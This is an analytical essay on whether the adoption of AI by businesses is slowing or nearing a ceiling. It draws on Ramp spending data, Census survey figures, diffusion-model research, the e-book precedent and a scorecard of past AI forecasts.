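Between August and October 2026, Kharazian argued in a series of posts that the case for ever-rising AI spending was weakening. The first, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, pointed to low uptake of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the strongest model on the market. A month after its release, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text providers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of what they spent there. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kharazian took the low uptake to mean that businesses had reached the most they were willing to pay.

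One month is a short time to judge that, and later figures don't clearly support it. In October, the two companies' most capable models accounted for 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% the month before.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that median spending among the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Summer holidays may explain some of the drop, but some businesses also told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the company default. According to SaaStr's account of the October post, spending among the top 1% recovered to $9,568 in September, still 3.1% below July.

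Those numbers don't match because Ramp revises its estimates as late transactions arrive. It first put the July figure for the top 1% at about $7,400, then at $7,976, and by October at $9,873. The July estimate rose by a third, more than any monthly change the posts discuss. The top 1% is a small group, and Ramp warns that its median is volatile.

Other evidence makes the slowdown more believable. In October total AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65%, with spending on tokens up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. SaaStr calculates from Anthropic's filing and earlier statements that the company's revenue grew by only about 3 to 4% a month in August and September. Annualized revenue had risen from $47 billion to $65 billion between May and July. Anthropic's revenue comes from far more businesses than Ramp serves, so Ramp's unusual customers can't fully explain the slowdown.

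Falling prices explain much of the plateau in spending on tokens. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68, and then 21% in a single month in the autumn. After a 21% price fall, a customer has to use 27% more tokens just to spend the same amount. Since spending on tokens rose slightly in October, the number of tokens used must have grown by roughly 27 to 29% in a month.

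Neither chart measures the amount of work done with AI. The average price also falls when customers switch to smaller models, whose tokens may accomplish less, while a more efficient model can finish the same task with fewer tokens. SaaStr estimates that one of Anthropic's newer models saves about 40% per task, so a firm could cut its bill by up to that much while doing the same work.

If agents worked around the clock without anyone directing them, about a seventh of AI usage (14%) would fall on Sundays. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) found that Sunday's share of tokens on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The fall might also reflect a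 change in who the users are, as ordinary offices join startups whose engineers work weekends. Either way, hours of human work remain a sensible unit for *H*, but they would stop being one if agents did large amounts of unsupervised work, because AI could then affect far more work than the hours people spend using it.

Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for controlling AI spending. Its customers lean toward startups and technology companies, so the median American firm probably spends less than $16 per employee on AI. The data are still valuable because they record payments rather than opinions, and no official survey measures how much firms use AI in as much detail.

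### Near the limit, or barely begun

Some investors and economists take these figures as a sign that the enthusiasts are near their limit. Xu quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who argues that demand may be unlimited only when computing is almost free. He thinks firms will keep paying only if AI raises their revenue or lowers their costs, and neither has yet happened at scale. In the same article, Goldman Sachs estimates that total demand for tokens has grown about 18-fold since December 2025, but that demand for the most profitable models has grown half as fast. On this reading, a forecaster who expects other firms to follow the top 1% is projecting from customers whose own demand has stopped growing.

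The research firm SemiAnalysis took the opposite view in July 2026, estimating that the biggest customers provided most of the revenue and were very unlikely to cut their spending on models that year. The top 1% did cut back in August, but by October they were spending more than ever. The dip is weak evidence of a limit because it lasted only two months and coincided with large price cuts.

The other reading is that everyone else has barely begun using AI. At $20 a seat, $16 per employee would cover chatbot subscriptions for four in five workers but almost no use of agents. In the UK survey, 65% of businesses using or planning to use AI expected larger budgets for it, and 67% of adopters named limited skills or understanding as a barrier, which training could reduce.

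Both readings could be right, because they are about different firms. The top 1% matter most for the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the others matter more for the economy because they employ most of the workers. The main uncertainty for the economy is whether heavy use depends on having many software engineers. If it does, a hotel or a building firm will never spend like a startup, however skilled its staff become, and early adopters' spending won't help predict what other firms will spend.

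The best evidence against that comes from customer service, whose share of the spending that Ramp can classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Ramp only recently began tracking departments, and part of the rise reflects a fall in engineering's spending. But customer service is work that millions of people do in ordinary companies. Kharazian expects it to run mostly on cheaper, faster models, so AI could take on a much larger share of that work with little change in spending.

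## What a slowdown in adoption does and does not show

The heaviest spenders on AI cut back in August 2026 but were spending more than ever by October. The number of adopters can also stall and recover, though over years instead of months. An adoption curve flattens as it nears its ceiling, but it also flattens when later buyers are slow to follow the first ones or when a recession makes people put off buying. Forecasters who fit curves are inclined to interpret any slowdown as a sign of a ceiling, because fitted ceilings tend to be close to the current level of adoption.

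Most research on pauses uses annual sales of consumer products, which can fall while the number of owners keeps growing. If a million people buy their first dishwasher one year and 700,000 the next, sales have fallen by 30%, but there are 700,000 new owners. In a survey such as the BTOS, a pause like this would appear as a slower rise in the share of firms using AI.

### Enthusiasts and pragmatists

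The best-known account of a pause in adoption comes from Geoffrey Moore's marketing book *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), which splits the buyers of a new technology into an early market and a mainstream market. Early buyers like the technology itself or see a chance to get ahead of their rivals, and they will put up with missing features and poor support. Mainstream buyers want a complete, reliable product that works with what they already have. They trust only buyers like themselves, so praise from early buyers doesn't persuade them. In Moore's account, sales therefore stop after about the first 16% of adopters until the seller changes its product and marketing.

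The evidence for Moore's chasm is weak. Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006) note in *Blazing Saddles* that managers took up the idea enthusiastically although almost no empirical study had supported or refuted it, and that Moore offers only a few anecdotes. Rogers, whose adopter groups Moore borrowed, rejected the chasm, arguing that people's readiness to adopt varies continuously, with no sharp break between groups.

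Even if Moore is right, the chasm could hardly explain a future slowdown in American firms' overall use of AI. The chasm comes after the first 16% of eventual adopters. That is 16% of all firms if every firm eventually adopts AI, and less if some never do, but the BTOS rate is already about 25%. The idea could still apply to a single product or industry with few adopters so far, such as AI agents in hotels.

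### The saddle

In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) looked for dips in US sales of 32 consumer electronics products. They called a dip a saddle if sales fell at least 10% below an early peak (20% on their stricter definition), stayed down for at least two years and later passed the old peak. Between a third and a half of the products had one. These saddles lasted five years on average, with an average fall in sales of 32%.

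Their explanation is a milder version of Moore's, in which the early market has only a little influence on the mainstream. In their simulations, more than half of new products had a saddle when that influence was weak. Fewer than 5% had one when the two groups influenced each other almost as strongly as people within each group influenced one another.

The 2006 article turns this into a pair of Bass equations. Let *E* be the number of adopters so far in an early group of size *N_E*, and *M* the number in a main group of size *N_M*, with *N* the two sizes added together:

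$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\left(p_E+q_E\frac{E}{N_E}\right)(N_E-E)$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\left(q_M\frac{M}{N}+c\,\frac{E}{N}\right)(N_M-M)$$

The early group follows an ordinary Bass curve. Nobody in the main group adopts independently, so adoption there starts only through the influence of early adopters, which has strength *c*. The table sets *c* at 0.02, the article's estimate for personal computers, and uses the article's average values for the other parameters (*p_E* = 0.02, *q_E* = 0.75, *q_M* = 0.5, and an early group of 16%). It gives new adopters as a percentage of everyone who will eventually adopt.

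| Year | New adopters, early group | New adopters, main group | All new adopters | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 9% |
| 7 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 26% |

New adoptions fall by about a third between year 5 and year 9, although the total number of adopters more than doubles. A forecaster who treated the year 5 peak as the midpoint of a logistic curve would put the ceiling on adoption at about 18%, when the true figure is 100%. New adoptions would not dip if early adopters influenced the main group as strongly as its own members do, with *c* at 0.5.

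Goldenberg and colleagues fitted these equations to seven products. Sales of six had dipped, and the model reproduced the dip for four: personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. For all seven products, the estimated influence between groups was lower than the influence within them. These results support their explanation only modestly, because they estimated five or six parameters per product from 17 to 30 annual figures, and a model that flexible can fit many curves.

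Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, tested a similar model on 33 data series and found it fitted better than the Bass model. They also showed that a dip between two such groups can end without any change to the product, contrary to Moore. But they warn that total sales alone are rarely enough to identify what caused them.

Evidence on business products is thinner. For the 2006 article, Goldenberg and colleagues interviewed 30 senior managers from Israeli technology firms, 22 of whom had seen a saddle in at least one product. The median drop was 20%. Only 11 managers blamed a gap between early and mainstream customers, although nearly all of them knew Moore's book. The researchers chose most of the managers from people they already knew, so the proportions may not hold for other firms.

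Some managers offered an explanation that is more relevant to AI. They said that early sales can be artificial, because a research lab may buy one unit to try it, or a loyal customer may find it awkward to refuse a major supplier. Sales then fall when the trials end, and recover only if customers find a business reason to buy. A company that pays for an AI pilot to learn about the technology is a similar early customer.

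### Recessions, new versions and prices

Products also stall for reasons unrelated to who the buyers are. *Getting a grip on the saddle* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2011) compared possible causes using sales of ten products, from refrigerators to DVD players, in 19 countries between 1950 and 2008. It defined a saddle as a fall in sales that lasted at least two years in a row and reached 10% or more below the peak.

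| | All products | Information and entertainment | Kitchen and laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a saddle | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| Years from takeoff to saddle | 9 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Households owning the product when it began | 31% | 26% | 33% |
| Years until sales passed the old peak | 8 | 6.6 | 8.5 |

Sales fell after takeoff in 148 of the 156 combinations of product and country in which they had taken off (95%). The average drop was 29%, and in 120 of the 148 cases sales eventually passed the old peak. Saddles are less common under a stricter definition that requires both a drop of about 20% and a full recovery. Only 46% of the 156 combinations met it, which is close to the 2002 result for the United States.

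Chandrasekaran and Tellis checked whether saddles tended to begin when the economy was shrinking. They did for kitchen and laundry products, but not for information and entertainment products. In both groups, saddles were more likely to begin when companies were patenting many important improvements, perhaps because buyers were waiting for a better version. But for information and entertainment products, recovery was also more likely when there were many such patents, so a burst of patents doesn't reliably predict what sales will do next.

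Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested for the chasm indirectly, using a measure they describe as a proxy. For each product, they calculated the average share of households that owned it when its saddle began in the other countries, then checked whether saddles were more likely near that level. They found this pattern for information and entertainment products, but not clearly for appliances. It fits a gap between two groups of buyers, but a successor product arriving everywhere at about the same time could also produce it.

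The study lacks the data to test the effect of prices. Buyers who expect a price cut may wait for it, so a falling price could slow adoption for a while, but the study can't distinguish these buyers from those waiting for a better product.

Sales do not always recover after a dip. Sales of video recorders in Portugal and Spain never returned to their peak, probably because DVD players replaced them. DVD player sales had recovered in only one of the ten countries where a saddle had begun, though some of the others may have needed more time.

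### E-books

E-books are a case where the early rise did not continue. In 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, predicted that physical books would be gone within five years, as Combs (2010) reported in *Will physical books be gone in five years?*

The accounting firm PwC made more careful forecasts, but they were also far too high. According to paidContent's *What will the global e-book market look like by 2016?*, PwC forecast in 2012 that e-books would make up half of a $21 billion American consumer book market by 2016, or about $10.5 billion. In 2013, PwC forecast e-book sales of $8.2 billion by 2017, which GeekWire reported would put e-books ahead of print for the first time.

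PwC also took the American and British markets, where e-books caught on early, as a sign of how others might develop. E-books already brought in more than 20% of book revenue in the United States in 2012, and PwC forecast that they would reach about 16% in Germany and 22% in Belgium by 2017.

By then American e-book growth was already stalling. *US publishers earning more revenue online than in store*, a 2014 news article, reported that publishers' e-book revenue was the same in 2013 as in 2012. PwC nevertheless expected print to keep shrinking. Its next outlook, according to Publishers Weekly, forecast that consumer spending on print and audio books would fall to $7.95 billion by 2018.

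The Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report* for 2025 shows that print brought in about $16.6 billion, or 76.3% of the $21.7 billion that publishers earned from consumer books. E-books of all kinds, including professional and academic ones, brought in $2.2 billion, equal to only 10% of consumer book revenue. The association had put the e-book share at 17% in 2016, so it had fallen as well as stalled.

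The e-book figures aren't fully comparable with PwC's forecast, because PwC counted what readers spent, while the association counts what publishers received and may miss some self-published books. But even if e-books brought in twice what the association reports, the total would be only about half of PwC's forecast for 2017.

A popular explanation for the slowdown in e-book adoption is that heavy readers switched first. Someone who reads 50 books a year gains far more from cheap, instant delivery than someone who reads two, and their switch moves 25 times as many sales. E-books would then take a large share of sales quickly and stall once the heavy readers had switched. This explanation, a case of selection on gains, is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

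If heavy readers had adopted e-books first, the e-book share of spending should have been higher than the share of people with a device to read them on. According to paidContent, PwC estimated that about 30% of American adults had an e-reader or tablet in early 2012, when e-books brought in a little over 20% of revenue. The e-book share was therefore lower, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because many people bought tablets for other reasons. The explanation also doesn't account for the later fall in the e-book share, since heavy readers who had switched for good should have kept it up.

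High prices may have contributed to the slowdown in e-book adoption. Wischenbart's *How high ebook prices challenge ebook growth* used prices in several European countries to argue that PwC's 2014 forecasts were too optimistic. E-books also largely replaced the cheap mass-market paperback, which suggests that they suited one kind of book buying much better than the rest. A forecaster in 2012 who had looked at cheap paperbacks separately from other books might have predicted a lower ceiling for e-books than the combined figures suggested.

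### Two AI plateaus

With AI, commentators have made the opposite mistake. In June, Mousicos (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI had flattened at 41% in May, after ten months of growth. Mousicos wrote only that adoption "may be" levelling off, but linked this to companies' frustration at seeing little return.

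The share was 56.8% in October 2026, according to Kharazian, up nearly 16 percentage points in 17 months. It rose by a full percentage point in October, although spending was growing slowly. The earlier 41% was not a ceiling for Ramp's customers, and because they aren't typical firms, it could never have been one for American business as a whole.

A plateau in the share of firms paying one supplier can also be mistaken for a plateau in overall AI adoption. The FRED Blog notes that, in Ramp's data, the share of firms paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, while Anthropic's share has grown quickly. In October 2026, 40.6% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic.

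The other case is a chart of BTOS data that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. It showed AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% in July to 12%. The chart plotted an average of six successive surveys, which smooths out noise but can also make a single odd survey look like a trend, because one unusually low reading lowers the average for six rounds, or twelve weeks.

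Willison redrew the chart in November 2026. AI use among firms of the same size had risen from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. The Census Bureau had broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, and the jump from 12% to 30% is not evidence of growth.

In the newer series, large firms' use of AI in any business function has grown by about 11 points since February 2026, so the dip in summer 2025 can't have marked a ceiling on their use of AI in general. The series doesn't show whether the dip was real, or how long it would have lasted. Large firms may have stopped adding AI to the production of goods and services while they spread it through marketing and personnel.

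### Telling a pause from a ceiling

The plans of firms that don't use AI are one clue to whether growth will resume. Many of these firms should still intend to adopt AI if a recession or a wait for a better version has slowed adoption, but few will plan to if adoption is near its ceiling.

There is little evidence on this for AI. Executives' answers in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues imply that only about a fifth of the firms without AI expected to start using it within three years. By that survey's broad definition, adoption may be fairly close to its ceiling. But people base their plans on the products they know about. Few corn farmers in 1920 would have planned to buy a tractor, because tractors that suited their work didn't exist yet.

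Looking at slower groups separately also helps. In the table of early and main groups, total new adoptions fell by a third between year 5 and year 9, but in the main group alone they rose every year. A forecaster who could separate the two groups would have predicted the recovery. If adoption had reached a real ceiling, it would be slowing in every group.

By this test, American AI adoption isn't near a ceiling. In Willison's chart, use rises steadily from February to October 2026 in all seven size classes, from firms with one to four employees to those with 250 or more. Adoption among Ramp's customers has also climbed in every size class, though small firms lag behind the others. But firm size may be the wrong way to divide the population. If the division that matters is between office work and manual work, growth among offices in every size class could hide a stall among firms that do manual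 work.

The hardest sign to observe is whether users are dropping out, because the published BTOS rate doesn't separate firms that start from firms that stop. If the rate is flat because many firms stop, far more firms have tried the technology than currently use it. A better product could then raise the rate quickly by keeping more of the firms that try it, even if no more firms than before start using it.

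A rise in abandoned pilots does not necessarily show that companies are giving up AI. Mousicos cites an S&P Global finding that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilots, up from 17% a year earlier. A company that ends nine pilots and keeps the tenth still uses AI, and the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose substantially over the following year. Pilots may fail more often because companies are trying more of them.

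## How forecasts of AI adoption have fared so far

The flat months in Ramp's 2025 data misled people who had only a chart to work from. Other forecasters have predicted specific levels of AI use by specific dates, some of which have passed. Most of these forecasts looked no more than eighteen months ahead.

### Firms forecasting themselves

The BTOS asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to use it in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), by Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares those expectations with the use that firms reported six months later. At first, AI use grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

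The first and last comparisons in the table come from the trade news site TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. For the first comparison, the table applies both growth rates to the September 2023 rate of 3.7% to get the expected and actual shares. It also shows the error of a forecast that assumes no change.

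| Expectation given in | Use at the time | Expected | Actual | Firms' error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 3.7% | over 4.6% | 4.2% | at least 0.4 points too high | 0.5 points too low |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 18% | over 20% | just over 21% | up to 1 point too low | about 3 points too low |

In 2023, firms' forecasts of AI adoption were no more accurate than a naive forecast, but by late 2025 they were much more accurate. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but say they need a longer series to confirm it. Growth may instead have become steadier and therefore easier to predict.

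The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average forecast error within 2 percentage points. An error of 2 points was large in the early years, when it was more than half the level of use. Accuracy also varied greatly across industries. In late 2025, firms in finance and in professional services underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026. These firms were already among the heaviest users, so their growth should have slowed first if adoption was near a ceiling.

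National forecasts can also look accurate because individual errors cancel out. If five firms in a hundred plan to start using AI and don't, while five others start without having planned to, a forecast based on the firms' plans gets the total right but doesn't identify the new adopters.

The survey question changed in November 2025, which makes part of the record unusable. In August 2025, firms predicted their February 2026 use of AI under the old, narrower question, but that use was then measured with the new one. Comparing the two answers makes it look as if firms badly underestimated their use of AI.

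### What firms hoped to gain

Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. A 2019 Census survey had asked firms that used AI between 2016 and 2018 why they adopted it, and Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with each industry's later output, inputs and productivity. The most common reasons were to make processes better or more reliable, replace outdated processes, automate work and widen the range of goods or services.

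Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where firms had more often adopted AI to widen their range of products. The results for other motives were less clear. In industries where firms had wanted to automate work, labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although those industries used more capital and bought fewer outside services.

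This is a weak test of whether AI worked. So few firms used AI in 2018 that an industry's productivity mostly reflected firms without it, and an adopter could have achieved what it hoped for without moving the industry's figures. But a newer survey found a similar pattern for products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives around the end of 2025. The gains in revenue per worker that they attributed to AI were most closely associated with developing products and reaching customers, and less with cutting costs.

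The executives credited AI with raising labor productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated the 2025 gain from what the same executives said AI had done to their revenue and staff numbers, they got only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% elsewhere. They think revenue may lag behind real improvements. The executives may also overrate AI, as the software developers in METR's first trial did.

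Baslandze and colleagues defend their survey by showing that executives' year-ahead forecasts of their own sales, prices and wages come close to what happens. Sales forecasts can be checked against a company's accounts, but the accounts don't show what sales would have been without AI. When 2026 ends, the only direct check on the 3.0% forecast will be to ask the executives again. Forecasts of how many firms will adopt AI are therefore much easier to score than forecasts of what firms will gain from it, and the record so far is almost entirely about adoption.

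### An expert panel on working hours

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has put questions about AI to 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organizations, as well as to members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of the share of American work hours in which workers will use generative AI.

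| End of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 3% to 5.1% | |
| 2027 | 8% | 5% to 15% | |
| 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% | 10% |

The institute said in advance that it would settle the question with the survey run by Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose estimate for August 2025 was 5.7%. More than three-quarters of the experts had therefore chosen a central figure that was too low. The forecasts were only a few months old, since the questionnaire quoted other data from September 2025, so the experts had mainly underestimated the current level of adoption rather than misjudged its future.

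The experts had been told that the figure for September 2024 was 2%, which came from an early version of the survey paper. A later version put it at 4.1% for November 2024. The experts forecast 4%, so they expected use to double in fifteen months. Their forecast was too low because it started from the wrong number, but they probably overestimated growth. If they had seen 4.1% and still expected use to double, they would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high.

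Even the corrected baseline of 4.1% is uncertain. It is the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, which includes both the experts' 4% and the 5.7% that proved them wrong. One question isn't enough to tell whether experts forecast AI use well.

Use rose by 1.6 percentage points in the nine months to August 2025. If it keeps rising at the same pace in percentage points, it will pass 8% in autumn 2026, more than a year before the experts expected, and reach about 17% at the end of 2030, almost exactly what they forecast. Two readings nine months apart are weak evidence for either conclusion. Poleg, who tracks the series, says the share of hours rose slowly up to the second quarter of 2026.

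Much of the disagreement among the experts was about how high adoption could go. Those with low forecasts pointed to plumbers, bartenders and other workers who have little use for a chatbot. Those with high forecasts replied that a construction worker could use AI for safety checks and planning, and that AI was being added to email, documents and other software that people already used. Some thought AI would assist fewer hours of work because it would replace jobs altogether.

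One expert pointed out that the measure is flawed because the share of hours spent using AI could fall while AI did more of the work. Suppose a lawyer used to spend five hours writing a brief, and AI now does it in 30 minutes. The survey might count half an hour of AI use for that lawyer, but five hours for one who works alongside AI the whole time and saves nothing. A forecaster could therefore predict AI's effects correctly and still get this question wrong.

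### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is also on the panel, reviewed about eighteen months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concluded that forecasts by superforecasters and the public had been the furthest below the outcome, AI experts had done somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low.

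The conclusion is based mainly on questions about what AI can do and how much money it earns. The table groups the main examples by subject.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
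| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic combined, annualized | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Use: share of work hours | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economy: GDP and employment | no large effect yet (most forecasters) | no large effect yet |

The software-task forecast was only about eight months too slow, but the FrontierMath forecast was years too slow. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* was also off by years, expecting the best model to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched that score soon after the survey closed.

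Only one row, the 4% forecast with the faulty baseline, is about use. Todd describes it as a share of work tasks, although the question was about hours. The outcome was within Todd's range, and Todd thinks a forecast of 12% for 2027 could still be right. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts predicted similar levels of use, while the public expected much less by 2030.

Revenue is a poor measure of adoption because a few customers provide most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic could beat every revenue forecast while the number of firms paying them stayed the same. Todd may also prove too optimistic about revenue, which he forecast would reach $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

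*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI rapidly taking over AI research, and it overestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

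AI passed the level in mathematics that experts had forecast for 2030 more than four years early, while firms' use of AI in 2026 was within about a point of what they had expected. Evidently, an unexpected jump in what models can do does not produce an equal jump in use within a year. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that organizations set the pace of adoption, but the same pattern would also appear if benchmarks measured skills that few businesses need.

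### An adoption path borrowed from older technologies

Economic models have longer horizons, and they need an adoption path for years in which there are no data. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published its projection in 2025. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, multiplies five numbers:

$$\text{gain}(t)=E\times V\times C\times \ell\times A(t)$$

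*E* is the share of the economy's work that AI could do, which Arnon puts at 40%. *V* is the part of that work worth automating, 23%. *C* is the saving in labor costs, 25% at first and rising to 40%, and *ℓ* is labor's share of income from the work. *A*(*t*) is the share of the work worth automating in which firms have adopted AI by year *t*. Multiplying *E* by *V* gives just under 10% of GDP, and Arnon expects this to reach about 15% over two decades. If *ℓ* is about 60%, the long-run gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 3.6%, close to the 3.7% that Arnon projects for 2075.

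Arnon based *A*(*t*) on the spread of personal computers from 1981, the internet from 1995, cloud computing from 2006 and smartphones from 2007, each dated from its first mass-market product. Workplace adoption of all four followed a similar course, reaching 40 to 50% by the end of the first decade and growing much more slowly after that. Arnon extended their common pattern to 35 years and applied it to AI starting in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

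The four curves measure different things. The computer and internet curves count workers who use the technology, while the cloud computing curve counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it. The smartphone curve counts industries in which at least 2% of job advertisements mention the technology. Arnon applies the combined curve to tasks, which none of the four curves measures.

Arnon's published alternative raises *E* from 40% to 48% and keeps the same adoption path. We can estimate the effect of a different path by moving the projected yearly gains, which peak at 0.2 points in 2032, earlier or later and adding them up. The rows for different paths and for doubling *V* are approximate, as is the 2035 figure for a higher *E*.

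| Assumption | Gain by 2035 | Gain by 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| Arnon's baseline | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Adoption three years earlier | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Adoption three years later | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| AI could do 48% of work | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Twice as much of that work is worth automating | 3.0% | 7.4% |

An error in the speed of adoption matters a great deal in 2035 but hardly at all in 2075, while an error in *E* or *V*, which together set the ceiling, matters in every year. The 23% for *V* is the more doubtful of the two. It comes from a 2024 study in which Svanberg and colleagues estimated how much visual work, such as inspecting products, was worth automating with computer vision. Computer vision is a different kind of AI from language models, and the cost of reaching a given score with a language model has since fallen about 13-fold a year.

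The forecast adoption path already looks too slow, judged by the share of workers using the technology. About 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, while the older technologies took about ten years to reach that share. But the average user spent only about a seventh of the working week using generative AI. An office worker with a computer in 1991 probably used it for much longer, so the same share of workers may represent much less use of AI than of computers.

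The projection is harder to judge by hours of use. If the 5.7% of hours assisted by AI in August 2025 were all work worth automating, AI would already have covered more than half of the 10% of the economy that Arnon expects it to affect at current levels. The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 is higher than Arnon's projection for the mid-2040s. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because an hour in which someone uses a chatbot to polish an email counts as assisted but may save nothing. The rest is disagreement about the maximum share of the economy that AI will affect, and no survey so far has measured the two separately.

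### Why the ceiling remains untested

Most of the forecast errors that can be measured so far come from misjudged speed and from definitions. In 2023, firms expected use to grow almost twice as fast as it did, and in 2025, firms in finance and professional services expected too little growth. The experts' forecast of working hours was wrong mainly because the starting point was measured incorrectly. The data can't yet show errors about the ceiling, because the ceiling barely affects forecasts over a year or so.

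A change in definition can also make a forecast impossible to score. The three logistic curves fitted earlier to the old BTOS figures predicted that between 13% and 16% of firms would be using AI in August 2026. The published rate that summer was above 20%, but it measured something different because the Census Bureau had changed its question. All three forecasts may have been good, but there is no longer a series to check them against.

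The Forecasting Research Institute wrote rules to keep its question on work hours answerable until 2030. It named the survey that would settle the answer and said that it would use the midpoint if the survey reported a range. If the survey stopped, a panel of experts would choose a similar one or, if none existed, estimate the figure itself. These rules could not protect the question from a revision to the starting figure.

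## How to estimate the uptake that remains

An estimate of how many firms have yet to adopt AI should start with one question and one population, just as the Forecasting Research Institute decided how it would measure AI use before anyone made a forecast. Allen's Federal Reserve note (2026) cites a comparison by Crane, Green and Soto of 16 surveys, whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the BTOS may miss much of the AI use that the European Union's survey picks up by asking about eight specific technologies.

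The right measure depends on the decision. A software supplier needs the number of paying firms, and a finance ministry needs the share of working hours. The example below uses the share of American firms that reported in the BTOS that they had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. That share rose from 17.3% in the period ending November 16, 2025 to 24.6% in the period ending October 4, 2026, the last before the U.S. Census Bureau reworded the question. These figures come from Kent Applied's copy of the Census releases, which matches the 19.8% that the Bureau published for the round ending May 3.

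The U.S. Census Bureau also draws a new sample of firms every year. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* gives July 26, 2026 as the last day of the sample that began in July 2025. In that sample, the adoption rate rose from 17.3% to 21.5% over 34 weeks, or 6.4 percentage points a year. In the first ten weeks of the new sample, it rose from 21.8% to 24.6%, or about 15 points a year. Adoption may have sped up, but firms new to the survey may also answer differently. I would therefore fit curves to the whole period rather than only the last ten weeks.

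### Separate groups, separate ceilings

A total made up of several S-curves need not be an S-curve, so the forecaster should estimate a ceiling for each group of firms and then add them up. If group *g* contains a share *w_g* of the population and has a ceiling *m_g*, the overall ceiling is

$$m=\sum_g w_g m_g$$

The estimate depends as much on how firms are weighted as on the ceiling for each group. Suppose 90% of firms with 250 or more employees will eventually use AI, but only 40% of smaller firms will. The larger firms are 0.9% of all firms and provide 56.2% of jobs. Adoption would then level off at about 40% of firms, which provide about 68% of jobs.

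Large firms are also moving faster. In Willison's six-survey averages, their adoption rate rose from about 30% to 40.7% in 36 weeks. A logistic curve through those two figures reaches about 50% two years later if the ceiling is 50%, and about 70% if the ceiling is 90%. That 20-point difference among large firms matters more for the economy than any difference likely to appear in the national rate.

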